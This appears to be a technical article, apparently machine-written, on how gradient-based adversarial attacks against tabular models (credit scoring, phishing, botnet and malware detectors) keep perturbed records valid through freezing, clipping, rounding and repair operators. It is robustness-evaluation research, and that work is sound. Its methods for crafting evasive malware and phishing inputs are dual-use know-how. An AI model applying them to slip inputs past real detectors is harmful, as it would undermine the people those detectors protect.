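# Repair and projection operators for dependent tabular features in iterative adversarial attacks

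## What a gradient attack must keep valid in a table

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine learning model gives a wrong answer. Most early research concerned images, where a change too faint to see can make a model assign the wrong label. Models that use tabular data, such as credit scoring models and phishing filters, have the same weakness. Developers attack their own models to measure how often a small change to a record flips the decision, but the measurement is useful only if the changed record could really occur. Real records follow rules, for example that a loan runs for a whole number of months and that a total equals the sum of its parts. The usual attacks come from work on images and do not enforce such rules. Repair and projection operators adjust the changed record so that it follows the rules again, either during the attack or after it.

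### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a record $x$ (a list of $d$ numbers), the correct label $y$, and access to the model's internals. The model's loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, grows as the output moves away from the correct label. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to raise it.

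The attacker may move the record only a limited distance. The perturbation ball contains all points within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original record under a chosen norm:

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the attack the form that later work adopted:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

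The sign of each feature's entry in the gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising that feature would raise the loss. The attack moves every feature by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the new point lies outside the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the original point, the projection $\Pi$ replaces it with the nearest point in the ball. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, which measures the largest change to any single feature, the projection cuts each feature back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Under the $L_2$ norm, which measures straight-line distance, it shrinks the whole displacement to length $\varepsilon$. The next round starts from the projected point.

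An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. Many small steps usually work better because the gradient changes along the way. To test PGD's reliability, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points in the ball around individual test images. The final loss values clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes that PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack. But the evidence for its strength comes from images, where staying inside the ball satisfies nearly every constraint on the attacker. Tables have additional constraints, so the result does not automatically carry over to them.

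### Why a small change can make a record impossible

A pixel can take any value in a fixed range, whatever its neighbours are. If an attack pushes a pixel outside that range, clipping it back is enough to keep the image valid. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) also contrasts images with tables on this point.

A loan record might have four features: an amount of 10,000, a monthly rate of 1%, a term of 36 months and an instalment of 332.14, which follows from the other three by the standard annuity formula. One gradient step might change these to 10,200, 1.02%, 36.4 months and 325. All four changes are small, but the lender sets the rate, so the applicant cannot change it, and no loan runs for 36.4 months. The instalment is also wrong, because a loan of 10,200 over 36 months at the original rate costs 338.79 a month.

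This happens because each entry of the gradient describes the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed, so the calculation does not tie the instalment to the amount. The failure is common in practice. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) ran plain PGD on a credit scoring network in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*. The attack flipped the decision on 22.2% of the loans but produced no valid records.

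An invalid record is also easy to stop. *TabularBench*, a benchmark for tabular models by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, describes a typical deployment in which the system computes some features after the user submits the rest, then quarantines any record whose features contradict one another. An applicant in such a system cannot enter the instalment directly. A robustness test that lets the attack set it freely therefore measures the model on inputs that the system would never pass on.

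### Four types of constraint and a grammar for them

The valid set $\Omega$ contains all feature vectors that satisfy every domain constraint. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) sorts the constraints into four types. Some features are frozen, meaning the attacker cannot change them. Bounds set a feature's lowest and highest values. Data types restrict a feature to whole numbers or to a list of categories. Relation constraints link two or more features.

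All four fit into a small grammar that Simonetto and colleagues published in 2021, in slightly different symbols:

$$\omega ::= \psi \bowtie \psi' \;\mid\; f \in \{\psi_1, \dots, \psi_k\} \;\mid\; \omega \wedge \omega' \;\mid\; \omega \vee \omega'$$

$$\psi ::= x_i \;\mid\; f \;\mid\; c \;\mid\; \psi \circ \psi'$$

The first line defines a constraint $\omega$, which can be a comparison between two numeric expressions (where $\bowtie$ is any of $<, \le, =, \ne, \ge, >$), a statement that a feature's value is in a list, or two constraints joined by "and" ($\wedge$) or "or" ($\vee$). The second line defines a numeric expression $\psi$, which can be the value $x_i$ that feature $i$ had in the original record, the current value of a feature $f$, a constant $c$, or two expressions joined by one of the four arithmetic operations (written $\circ$).

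| Type | Example | In the grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen feature | The applicant cannot change the rate | $\text{rate} = x_{\text{rate}}$ |
| Bound | The lender offers 1,000 to 40,000 | $(1000 \le \text{amount}) \wedge (\text{amount} \le 40000)$ |
| Data type | The term is a whole number of months from 12 to 60 | $\text{term} \in \{12, 13, \dots, 60\}$ |
| Relation | Total debt is mortgage debt plus card debt | $\text{total} = \text{mortgage} + \text{card}$ |

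Besides freezing features, the symbol $x_i$ can limit them to changing in one direction. In network traffic, an attacker who controls a machine can open extra connections but cannot undo those already made, which gives $f \ge x_i$. The "or" allows conditional rules. For example, "if a web address contains *http*, it contains a slash" becomes $(\text{http} \le 0) \vee (\text{slash} > 0)$. The grammar has no power operator, but the annuity formula raises a number to the power of the term. Since the term takes only a few dozen whole values, a user can still write the rule as a long "or" with one case for each value, using repeated multiplication for the power.

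An attack can restore a frozen feature, a bound or a whole number by correcting one feature at a time. Relations are harder to restore, because correcting one feature may break a rule that it shares with another. The types overlap more than the table suggests. Most models receive a categorical feature as one-hot columns, one per category, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 elsewhere, so a data type in the original table becomes a relation among several model inputs. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways an attack can break this relation: a value other than 0 or 1, several active columns, or no active column.

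Someone also has to write down the constraints, and any errors in them carry over to the valid set. Simonetto and colleagues set the bounds for their credit data at the most extreme values in the training set, so a loan slightly larger than any in that set counts as invalid, even if the lender would grant it.

### The region the attack should search

A constrained attack has to find a misclassified point in the intersection of the perturbation ball and the valid set:

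$$x' \in B_\varepsilon(x) \cap \Omega$$

Simonetto and colleagues define the allowed perturbations this way in their 2024 paper. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) builds the same region into PGD as a feasible domain that combines the norm bound with the domain constraints. In principle, one can replace $\Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}$ with a projection onto this region and run the loop as before, but that projection takes little computation for some valid sets and a great deal for others.

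The intersection always contains the original record, which is valid because it came from a real object, but it can be very small. Switching a one-hot category changes two columns by 1 each, an $L_2$ distance of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ if those columns enter the distance at full scale. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the value in the 2024 experiments, a ball measured this way contains no change of category.

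A modified record can satisfy every constraint and still no longer fit its original label. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 53 studies, gives the example of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one feature has changed and the record is still valid, but the lender would now be right to refuse the loan. Whether the original label still applies therefore has to be judged separately from the constraints.

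### Penalties, projection, repair and a final check

Attacks deal with constraints in four ways, and most combine several.

A penalty term changes the loss. Simonetto and colleagues translate each constraint into a function that is zero when the record satisfies the constraint and grows with the violation. The rule $\psi_1 \le \psi_2$ becomes $\max(0, \psi_1 - \psi_2)$, and $\psi_1 = \psi_2$ becomes $|\psi_1 - \psi_2|$. For membership of a list, the penalty is the distance to the nearest permitted value. An "and" adds the penalties of its parts, while an "or" takes the smaller one. Their attack C-PGD then climbs the combined objective

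$$l(h(x), y) - \sum_{\omega_i \in \Omega} \text{penalty}(x, \omega_i)$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's output and $l$ its ordinary loss. (In this formula $\Omega$ stands for the list of constraints.) In the loan example, an instalment of 325 where the formula requires 338.79 adds a penalty of 13.79, and the gradient now pushes the instalment up and the amount down. It competes with the part of the gradient that is trying to fool the model, so the attack can stop at a point that still breaks the rule. The balance also depends on units, because a violation in euros can swamp one measured in counts. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) addresses this with explicit penalty variables that let a user treat some constraints as more important or stricter than others. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) measures violation by a sum of squares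 instead. The gradient of a squared violation fades as the violation shrinks, whereas that of an absolute value keeps its full size until the rule holds exactly.

Projection moves a point to the nearest point in a set, as measured by a stated norm. A repair operator is any map that restores some or all of the constraints, even if it moves the point farther than necessary. In an example from the software library of Simonetto and colleagues, the constraint is $F_0 = F_1 + F_2$ and the faulty row is $(0, 1, 2)$. The library's repair overwrites $F_0$ with the sum and returns $(3, 1, 2)$, a move of length 3. The $L_2$ projection onto the same constraint is $(1, 0, 1)$, a move of length $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. Projection spreads the correction across all three features, so it undoes part of the change the attack just made to $F_1$ and $F_2$. The repair changes only $F_0$, the derived feature,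 whose value is a fixed function of the others.

Some operators are both repairs and projections. Clipping a feature to its bounds, for example, is a repair that also yields the nearest point within the bounds. Papers often use the two words interchangeably. CAPGD, the 2024 successor of C-PGD, has a repair operator that overwrites derived features. Simonetto and colleagues and *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) both describe it as projecting the example back into the valid space, but it is not a projection in the strict sense, because a nearer valid point usually exists.

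The order of repair and projection also matters, because the later step can undo the earlier one. A repair can move the record out of the ball, and a projection onto the ball can break a relation that the repair restored. The 2021 equation for C-PGD applies the repair first and then projects onto the ball, while CAPGD projects first and then repairs.

An evaluation therefore needs a final validity check that accepts or rejects each output without changing it. The 2024 evaluation code of Simonetto and colleagues accepts an output only if it satisfies the constraints, lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original and has the wrong predicted label. Equality constraints need a small numerical tolerance because computed decimals rarely match to the last digit. AURORA, a testing tool by Silva and colleagues, gives implausible examples less weight in the score but never zero weight, so impossible records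 can still lower a model's rating. It also checks only for faults in one-hot categories, so it would miss a wrong instalment.

### Four recurring datasets

Four datasets recur in experiments on these attacks. The figures below follow the 2024 paper by Simonetto and colleagues.

| Dataset | Task | Records | Features | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | Predict whether a borrower will repay a loan | 1,220,092 | 28 | 10 (3 linear, 7 nonlinear) |
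| URL | Detect phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 (7 linear, 7 if-then) |
| CTU-13 | Detect botnet traffic on a university network | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| WiDS | Predict survival in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 30 (linear) |

The instalment rule in the running example comes from LCLD, a dataset of loan records from the American platform Lending Club. LCLD has 47 model inputs after one-hot encoding, and 19 of its features are frozen because the lender controls them. In CTU-13, 324 of the 756 features are frozen. Only 0.7% of CTU-13 records are botnet traffic, whereas the URL data are evenly split between phishing and legitimate addresses.

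Published relation counts for the same dataset differ, both in total and in how many are linear. For CTU-13, Simonetto and colleagues reported 326 linear and 34 nonlinear relations in 2021, while the main text of the 2024 paper and *TabularBench* both list all 360 as linear. Projecting onto linear constraints takes much less computation. Part of the disagreement may come from how a rule is written. A cap of 1,500 bytes per packet is nonlinear as a ratio, bytes divided by packets, but multiplying both sides by the number of packets makes it linear. The 2024 paper also lists all 14 URL relations as linear in its main text but splits them seven and seven in its appendix. *TabularBench* gives LCLD 9 relations in one place and 10 in another, and WiDS 31 and 30. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* uses six relations on LCLD. Two results on the same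 dataset may therefore rest on different definitions of a valid example.

### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked records that the model still classifies correctly, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. Simonetto and colleagues count an invalid output as a failed attack and revert the record to its original form, which the model had classified correctly.

Suppose a model classifies 70 of 100 loans correctly, and an attack changes its answer on 50 of those 70. If 30 of the 50 altered records are invalid, only 20 attacks succeed and robust accuracy is 50%. Counting the invalid records as successes would lower robust accuracy to 20% and make the model look far weaker than it is on loans that could exist.

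Robust accuracy is best compared with the model's accuracy before the attack. The experiments attack only records of the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or loans the model should reject. On LCLD, the five neural networks in the 2024 study classify between 66.4% and 69.5% of these records correctly before any attack, so a robust accuracy of 60% is a modest drop. Some papers report attack success rates instead. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that the success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% only if the model classified every attacked record correctly beforehand.

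Robust accuracy depends as much on the attack as on the model. If an attack keeps producing invalid records, robust accuracy stays high and a fragile model appears safe.

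## Freezing features, clipping to bounds and rounding to valid types

Many attacks on tabular models enforce only frozen features, bounds and data types. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues listed eight earlier attacks by other groups. Seven could handle categorical features and four could handle whole numbers, but none could handle relations between features. The operators for freezing, clipping and rounding each take only a few lines of code, but it is harder to decide where to place them within a step. Applying them in the wrong order can undo most of the attack's changes to the input.

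### Freezing

An attack can keep a feature frozen by setting its entry in the gradient to zero before taking the step, which is known as masking, or by letting every feature move and then restoring the frozen feature's original value. The two methods leave the free features with different values.

Attacks that use the $L_2$ norm usually divide the gradient by its length, so that every step has a chosen length $\eta$. For example, suppose three features have the gradient $(3, 4, 12)$, which has length 13, and the third feature is frozen. If the attack masks the third entry first, the gradient becomes $(3, 4, 0)$, which has length 5, and the free features move by the full step $\eta\,(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. If the attack divides first, the step is $\eta\,(0.23, 0.31, 0.92)$. Resetting the frozen feature then removes the last entry, so the free features move a distance of $5\eta/13$, or about 38% of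 $\eta$.

How much of the step's length is lost depends on how much of the gradient falls on frozen features. In CTU-13, where 432 of the 756 features are free, the free features would keep $\sqrt{432/756}$ of each step's length, or 76%, if all gradient entries were equally large. They would keep less if the model relied mainly on features outside the attacker's control, such as an interest rate set by the lender. Under the $L_\infty$ norm there is no loss, because the sign step moves each feature by $\alpha$ regardless of the other features' gradients.

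Resetting after the projection can also keep the attack from reaching the edge of the perturbation ball. CAPGD starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$. In the example above, the projection onto the ball halves an unmasked step of that length, and the reset then leaves the free features only $0.38\varepsilon$ from where they started. A masked step would have taken them to the edge of the ball. If the step is repeated with the same gradient and step size, the free features settle at about $0.59\varepsilon$, because every step moves the frozen feature again and the projection then shrinks the whole displacement. With steps of $0.1\varepsilon$, the shortfall is under 1%. Resetting before the projection also avoids the shortfall.

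In 2021 Simonetto and colleagues computed the gradient over the mutable features only, which amounts to masking it before dividing by its length. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) describe a mask on the "sgn" term of the update, which in their $L_2$ attack stands for the gradient divided by its length. Their description fits masking either before or after the division, so anyone who reimplements the attack has to choose, and masking first is better.

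A mask does not correct a frozen feature that already has the wrong value. CAPGD runs once from the original record and once from a random point in the ball. If the random start changes the frozen features, they keep their random values throughout that run, and all of its outputs are invalid.

### Clipping to bounds

Clipping replaces a value below the lower bound with the lower bound, and a value above the upper bound with the upper bound. If each feature $i$ has bounds $l_i$ and $h_i$, the records within all the bounds form a box. The projection of a point $u$ onto the box is the point $z$ that minimises

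$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} (z_i - u_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad l_i \le z_i \le h_i .$$

Each term of the sum involves one feature and no constraint links two features, so the problem splits into $d$ separate problems with the solutions

$$z_i = \min(h_i, \max(l_i, u_i)).$$

Clipping is a true projection, including under the $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ norms, because it makes each difference $|z_i - u_i|$ as small as the bounds allow.

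The bounds can depend on the original record. If a connection count may only rise, a machine that made 12 connections gets a lower bound of 12. A frozen feature has both bounds at its original value. The $L_\infty$ ball is a box with sides at $x_i \pm \varepsilon$, so an $L_\infty$ attack can combine the ball, the domain bounds and the one-way rules into one interval per feature. If $\varepsilon$ lets the count change by 3 and the domain maximum is 14, the interval runs from 12 to 14. Clipping once to these combined intervals gives the exact projection onto the intersection, and clipping to the separate intervals one after another gives the same result in any order.

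Under the $L_2$ norm, a feature at a bound can waste step length, as a frozen feature does. For example, if a connection count is at its lower bound of 12 and the gradient step would reduce it, clipping cancels that part of the step. The attack can avoid this by masking the feature for that step only and letting it move again when its gradient entry changes sign. The problem is more common in tables than in photographs, because one-hot columns and many counts are exactly at a bound in the original record.

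### Projecting onto the ball and the box together

An attack that uses an $L_2$ ball, or an $L_1$ ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, must keep its result inside both the ball and the box defined by the feature bounds. Neither ball is itself a box, and projecting onto the two sets in turn does not in general give the nearest point of their intersection.

Suppose two features are scaled from 0 to 1, the original record is $(0.9, 0.5)$, and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ under the $L_2$ norm. A step proposes $(1.7, 1.1)$, a displacement of $(0.8, 0.6)$ with length 1. Projecting onto the ball halves the displacement and gives $(1.3, 0.8)$. Clipping then gives $(1.0, 0.8)$, which lies in both the ball and the box but is only 0.32 from the original. The true projection onto their intersection is $(1.0, 0.99)$, at the full distance of 0.5. The two-step result falls short because clipping cuts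 the move in the first feature from 0.4 to 0.1 without increasing the move in the second.

The exact projection takes little more work. It has the form

$$z_i = \min\big(h_i, \max(l_i,\; x_i + s\,(u_i - x_i))\big),$$

with one shrink factor $s$ between 0 and 1 for all features. If clipping alone already brings the point inside the ball, $s$ is 1. Otherwise the attack looks for the $s$ at which the clipped point lies exactly on the edge of the ball. The distance never falls as $s$ grows, so repeated halving of the search interval finds it quickly. In the example $s$ is 0.82, whereas projecting onto the ball first fixes it at 0.5. A cheaper remedy is to clip first and then shrink the displacement. The result stays in the box, because it lies on the straight line between two points of the box. Here it gives $(0.998, 0.990)$, almost the exact answer.

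Earlier attacks on image classifiers had this problem with the $L_1$ ball. Two attacks from 2019 and 2020, one of them SLIDE, projected onto the ball and then clipped each pixel to the range from 0 to 1. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that this kept the attacks from reaching part of the allowed region, and derived the exact projection onto that region.

Their derivation turns the problem into one about distances. Let $v_i = |u_i - x_i|$ be the distance that the step wants to move feature $i$, let $\gamma_i$ be the room between $x_i$ and the bound in that direction, and let $w_i$ be the distance that the projection will allow. The task is to minimise $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (v_i - w_i)^2$ subject to $0 \le w_i \le \gamma_i$ and $\sum_i w_i \le \varepsilon$. Only the limit on the sum links the features. Adding it to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ separates them again,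 and each feature then has the solution

$$w_i = \max\big(0, \min(v_i - \lambda,\; \gamma_i)\big).$$

If the distances add up to no more than $\varepsilon$ at $\lambda = 0$, then $\lambda = 0$ gives the solution. Otherwise, $\lambda$ must increase until they add up to exactly $\varepsilon$. The sum is piecewise linear and decreasing in $\lambda$, and its slope changes only at $v_i$ and $v_i - \gamma_i$. An algorithm can sort these $2d$ values, scan them to find the segment where the sum equals $\varepsilon$, and solve one linear equation for $\lambda$. Sorting takes the most time, so the running time grows as $d \log d$, the same as for the $L_1$ ball alone.

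Suppose a step would move three features by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, but the first can move only 0.1 before reaching its bound, and $\varepsilon = 0.6$. The ball projection subtracts 0.35 from each movement, stopping at zero, which gives $(0.45, 0.15, 0)$. Clipping to the bound then reduces this to $(0.1, 0.15, 0)$, a total of 0.25. The exact projection accounts for the bound when choosing $\lambda$, so it subtracts only $\lambda = 0.1$ and gives $(0.1, 0.4, 0.1)$, a total of 0.6.

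Croce and Hein proved that the two-stage version never ends farther from the original than the exact projection, and that it ends strictly closer under weak conditions. In simulated steps that changed fewer than about 50 inputs, the exact projection stayed on the surface of the ball while the two-stage version landed deep inside. They also ran four attacks with each projection on 1,000 images and two models. The exact projection raised the loss and lowered robust accuracy in almost every case, though the older attacks improved only slightly. Their complete attack, $L_1$-APGD, also adapts its step size and the number of pixels it changes. On 11 of 12 models it lowered robust accuracy by 1.4 to 11.7 points more than SLIDE did, but these gaps reflect the adaptive parts as well as the projection. On the twelfth model, whose defence obscures the gradient, SLIDE lowered robust accuracy by 8 points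 more.

The attack became part of $L_1$-AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks for measuring $L_1$ robustness. The two researchers who designed it also used it to train a classifier that was about 8 points more robust than the next best model at the time. Work on tabular data adopted the adaptive step sizes, which CAPGD takes from an earlier attack by the same two researchers, but not the joint projection. The 2024 paper on CAPGD defines its projection onto the ball alone. The 2023 version describes a single clip function for both the ball and the bounds but gives no rule for combining them. The lack of a joint projection probably matters most for tables with many binary features, because every binary feature starts on a bound. Simonetto and colleagues recommended the $L_1$ norm for such tables in 2021.

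### Rounding whole numbers

Rounding a value to the nearest whole number projects it onto the whole numbers, but the rounded value can break a constraint that the unrounded one satisfied. Suppose the original loan runs for 36 months and the perturbation ball allows a change of up to 1.7 months. A value of 37.6 lies within the ball but rounds to 38, which lies outside it.

Simonetto and colleagues solved this in 2023 by rounding in the opposite direction to the perturbation, back toward the original value:

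$$x'_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + \mathrm{sgn}(\delta_i)\,\lfloor |\delta_i| \rfloor, \qquad \delta_i = x'_i - x_i .$$

If the original value is 36, rounding toward it turns 37.6 into 37 and 34.4 into 35. The original value comes from a real record, so it is a whole number, and the result is therefore always a whole number too. The result is also within the bounds, because it lies between the original and perturbed values, which are both within them. The rounding never increases a feature's change, so the record cannot leave the ball under any of the usual norms. It weakens the attack, though, because each whole-number feature can lose up to a full unit of movement, compared with at most half a unit when rounding to the nearest value.

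Under the $L_\infty$ norm, an attack can still round to the nearest whole number if it first moves the bounds inward to whole numbers. For example, the interval from 34.3 to 37.7 becomes 35 to 37, and rounding a value and then clipping it to these bounds gives the nearest permitted whole number. Clipping to the original bounds would turn 38 into 37.7 and undo the rounding. Under the $L_2$ norm, moving the bounds inward is not enough, because how far one feature can move depends on how far the others have moved. Rounding each feature toward its original value still gives a point inside the ball, though often not the nearest valid one.

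The size of the ball limits which whole numbers any rounding rule can reach. The released version of CAPGD in TabularBench uses the $L_\infty$ norm by default, with $\varepsilon = 0.031$. This is 8/255, a common setting for images, where pixel values run from 0 to 255. If a table's features are scaled to run from 0 to 1, a whole-number feature with a range of fewer than 32 units cannot change at all with this $\varepsilon$. The loan term, which runs from 12 to 60, can change by at most one month.

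### Rounding at every step or once at the end

Rounding at every step can stall an attack. Suppose each step adds 0.3 months to a term of 36 months. The attack moves to 36.3, rounds back to 36, and repeats. After ten steps the term is still 36, whereas rounding only at the end would have given 39. An attack stalls when its steps are smaller than half a unit if it rounds to the nearest value, or smaller than a whole unit if it rounds back toward the original.

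Rounding back also enlarges small steps toward the original value but erases small steps away from it. If the original term is 36 months and the attack has reached 38, a step that lowers the term by 0.3, to 37.7, is rounded to 37 and becomes a full month. A step that raises it by 0.3, to 38.3, is rounded back to 38 and has no effect.

The step sizes of C-PGD show how easily this can happen. The attack starts with a step of $0.1\varepsilon$ and divides it by ten at fixed intervals. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the first step has length 0.05. One month of the loan term is $1/48$ of its range, or 0.021, so the first step changes the term only if more than 40% of its length falls on that feature. After the first reduction, the step has length 0.005, which is less than a quarter of a month even if only the term changes. In the 2023 experiments, which used ten iterations, the published schedule makes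 this reduction after the first iteration. The paper's update rule, as written, applies the repair, including the rounding, at every iteration, so the term can change only in the first one.

An attack can instead move through fractional values and round once at the end. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) does this for programs described by 22,761 binary features, each recording whether the program uses a certain Windows function. An attacker can add an unused function call without harming the program but cannot safely remove an existing one, so features may change only from 0 to 1.

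The attack takes 50 sign steps of size 0.02 and clips each feature to the range from 0 to 1, so a feature whose gradient stays positive can move from 0 to 1. The step size and count are meant to follow the gradient closely and keep rounding from suppressing the result. After the last step, the attack sets every feature above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0. A logical "or" with the original record then restores any call that the attack removed, which makes each feature's original value its lower bound. Finally, the attack keeps either the rounded record or the original, whichever has the higher loss.

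A second version draws a separate threshold for each feature uniformly between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.7 becomes 1 with 70% probability. Two other attacks keep every feature binary throughout. One sets many features per step, choosing those whose gradient entry is at least the gradient's Euclidean norm divided by $\sqrt{d}$, which is the size every entry would have if all were equal. The other sets only the single most promising feature per step. Both keep the best record they visit.

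The researchers trained one network normally and hardened four others by training each against one of the attacks. The table gives the percentage of malicious test programs that each network misclassified as harmless.

| Network | Fixed threshold at end | Random threshold at end | Many features per step | One feature per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 |
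| Hardened against fixed threshold | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 |
| Hardened against random threshold | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Hardened against many features | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 |
| Hardened against one feature | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 |

On the ordinary network, rounding at the end did exactly as well as setting many binary features at each step. An attack can keep features at valid values throughout if its steps are large enough to reach the next valid value. The attack that sets one feature per step was weaker, but it could add at most 50 calls, while the others had no such limit. Testing a network only against the attack it trained on can overstate its robustness. The network hardened against single changes (last row) had 7.9% evasion under its training attack but failed almost completely under both versions that round at the end. No single attack was strongest against all five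 networks.

Rounding only at the end can make the model classify the record correctly again. The attack computes its gradients at fractional points, which correspond to no real program, and the final rounding can shift thousands of features by up to half a unit with no further gradient check. A practical compromise is to keep the fractional point for the next step, but round a copy of it at each iteration and test the copy. The attack can then accumulate small steps and still stop at the first valid record that the model misclassifies.

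### Choosing a category

Categorical features raise the same difficulty in a sharper form. After a gradient step, the one-hot columns of a feature hold a vector $v$ of arbitrary numbers, and the repair has to turn it into a vector with a single 1. Let $e_j$ be the vector with its 1 in column $j$. Its squared $L_2$ distance from $v$ is

$$\|v - e_j\|^2 = \|v\|^2 - 2v_j + 1 .$$

Only the term $-2v_j$ depends on $j$, so the nearest valid vector has its 1 where $v$ is largest, and choosing the largest column is an exact projection. If the columns for renting, owning and having a mortgage hold $(0.7, 0.1, 0.4)$, the squared distance is 0.26 to "rent" and 0.86 to "mortgage", so the projection keeps the applicant as a renter.

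The original category's column starts at 1 and the others start at 0. To switch from "rent" to "mortgage" by changing both columns equally, the attack must lower the first by more than 0.5 and raise the second by more than 0.5. The point where the two columns are equal is already 0.71 from the original under the $L_2$ norm, outside a ball with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. If the attack also projects after every step, the columns return to $(1, 0, 0)$ each time, so the changes never accumulate.

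*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by choosing categories from a running total of gradients instead of from the columns themselves. Its attack, TabPGD, is a version of PGD that keeps every feature's type valid as it runs. TabPGD measures each change to a numerical feature as a fraction of that feature's range $R_i$, and allows at most $\varepsilon = 1/30$ of the range. It runs for up to 100 iterations with a step size of $\alpha = \varepsilon/100$. In the full CaFA system, a solver then adjusts TabPGD's output to satisfy relations between features.

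| Line | Operation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Start from a random record that satisfies the type constraints and lies near the original. |
| 2 | Set the gradient total for the one-hot columns to zero. |
| 3 | Begin an iteration. |
| 4 | Compute the gradient $g$ of the model's loss at the current record. |
| 5 | Compute a trial record by moving each feature by $\alpha R_i\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_i)$. |
| 6 | Add the one-hot entries of $g$ to the total. |
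| 7 | Copy the continuous features from the trial record. |
| 8 | Round the whole-number features of the trial record to the nearest integer and copy them. |
| 9 | For each categorical feature, select the category with the largest gradient total. |
| 10 | Clip the features to their permitted ranges. |
| 11 | Clip the numerical features to within $\varepsilon R_i$ of the original. |
| 12–14 | If the model now gives a wrong answer, return the record and stop. |
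| 15–16 | Otherwise repeat, and report failure when the iterations run out. |

The total starts at zero for every category, so the original category has no initial advantage. Suppose the first gradient over rent, own and mortgage is $(-0.3, 0.1, 0.2)$. TabPGD immediately selects "mortgage". At the new record the gradient is $(-0.1, 0.3, -0.1)$, so the total becomes $(-0.4, 0.4, 0.1)$ and the choice changes to "own". A third gradient of $(0, -0.1, 0.1)$ makes the total $(-0.4, 0.3, 0.2)$, and the choice remains "own". A rule based only on the latest gradient would have switched back to "mortgage" and might have kept alternating. Using the total allows a switch when the gradients favour a category over several steps, and reduces the effect of any single gradient.

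Categories are also exempt from the distance limit, which applies only to numerical features, so a switch from "rent" to "mortgage" uses none of $\varepsilon$. This avoids the problem of the small ball, but TabPGD and an $L_2$ attack such as CAPGD therefore search different regions, and their success rates are not directly comparable.

The procedure keeps a running total for categories but not for whole-number features. Line 5 moves a feature by $R_i/3000$, and line 8 rounds the result to the nearest integer. For an age that ranges from 17 to 90, the step is 0.024 years, so rounding cancels it every time. Taken literally, the printed procedure can move a whole-number feature away from its random starting value only if the feature's range is at least 1,500. In one example from the tests on real phishing pages, the finished attack lengthened a web address from 112 to 113 characters and removed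 one of its 15 digits. The random start, the solver, or software that keeps unrounded values between steps could explain both changes. A running total for whole-number features would remove the doubt about whether the steps can change them.

TabNet, a neural network architecture for tables, represents each category as a list of learned numbers, called an embedding, instead of using one-hot columns. Ben-Tov and colleagues took a gradient step on the embedding and then selected the category whose embedding was closest in straight-line distance. This is again a projection onto a finite set of points, and it can stall in the same way when the step is too short to reach another category. They searched for the step size that made the attack most successful.

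TabPGD tends to change many features slightly, so a further procedure, CWL0, freezes features to reduce the number changed. It runs TabPGD, gives each feature the score $g_i\delta_i/R_i$, freezes the feature with the lowest score and runs TabPGD again, for up to 30 rounds. The product $g_i\delta_i$ estimates how much the change to feature $i$ contributed to the loss. For a categorical feature, CWL0 adds up the scores of its columns and freezes all of them or none. CWL0 cut the number of changed features by up to half. Successful records from the full system differed from their originals in 15% to 30% of features on average.

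One comparison indicates how much an attack can achieve with valid types and suitable steps while ignoring relations between features. On a phishing dataset with ten features, the researchers checked the attacks' outputs against rules mined from the data, which the attacks could not access. A tuned version of plain PGD produced records that fooled the model and satisfied the rules in 3.3% of cases, compared with 77.7% for CaFA. The two attacks also differ in how they scale their steps and how many features they change, so the gap does not measure the effect of rounding or category selection alone. Five of the ten features are categorical, so an attack that ignores types has many ways to produce an invalid record.

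## Recomputing derived features from their inputs

Freezing, clipping and rounding correct one feature at a time, so they cannot fix an instalment that no longer matches its loan. Recomputation overwrites a derived feature, such as the instalment, with the value its formula gives for the current inputs. It takes about one line of code per rule and makes the rule hold exactly, provided that the rules run in the right order and no other constraint restricts the derived feature.

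### The repair in CAPGD

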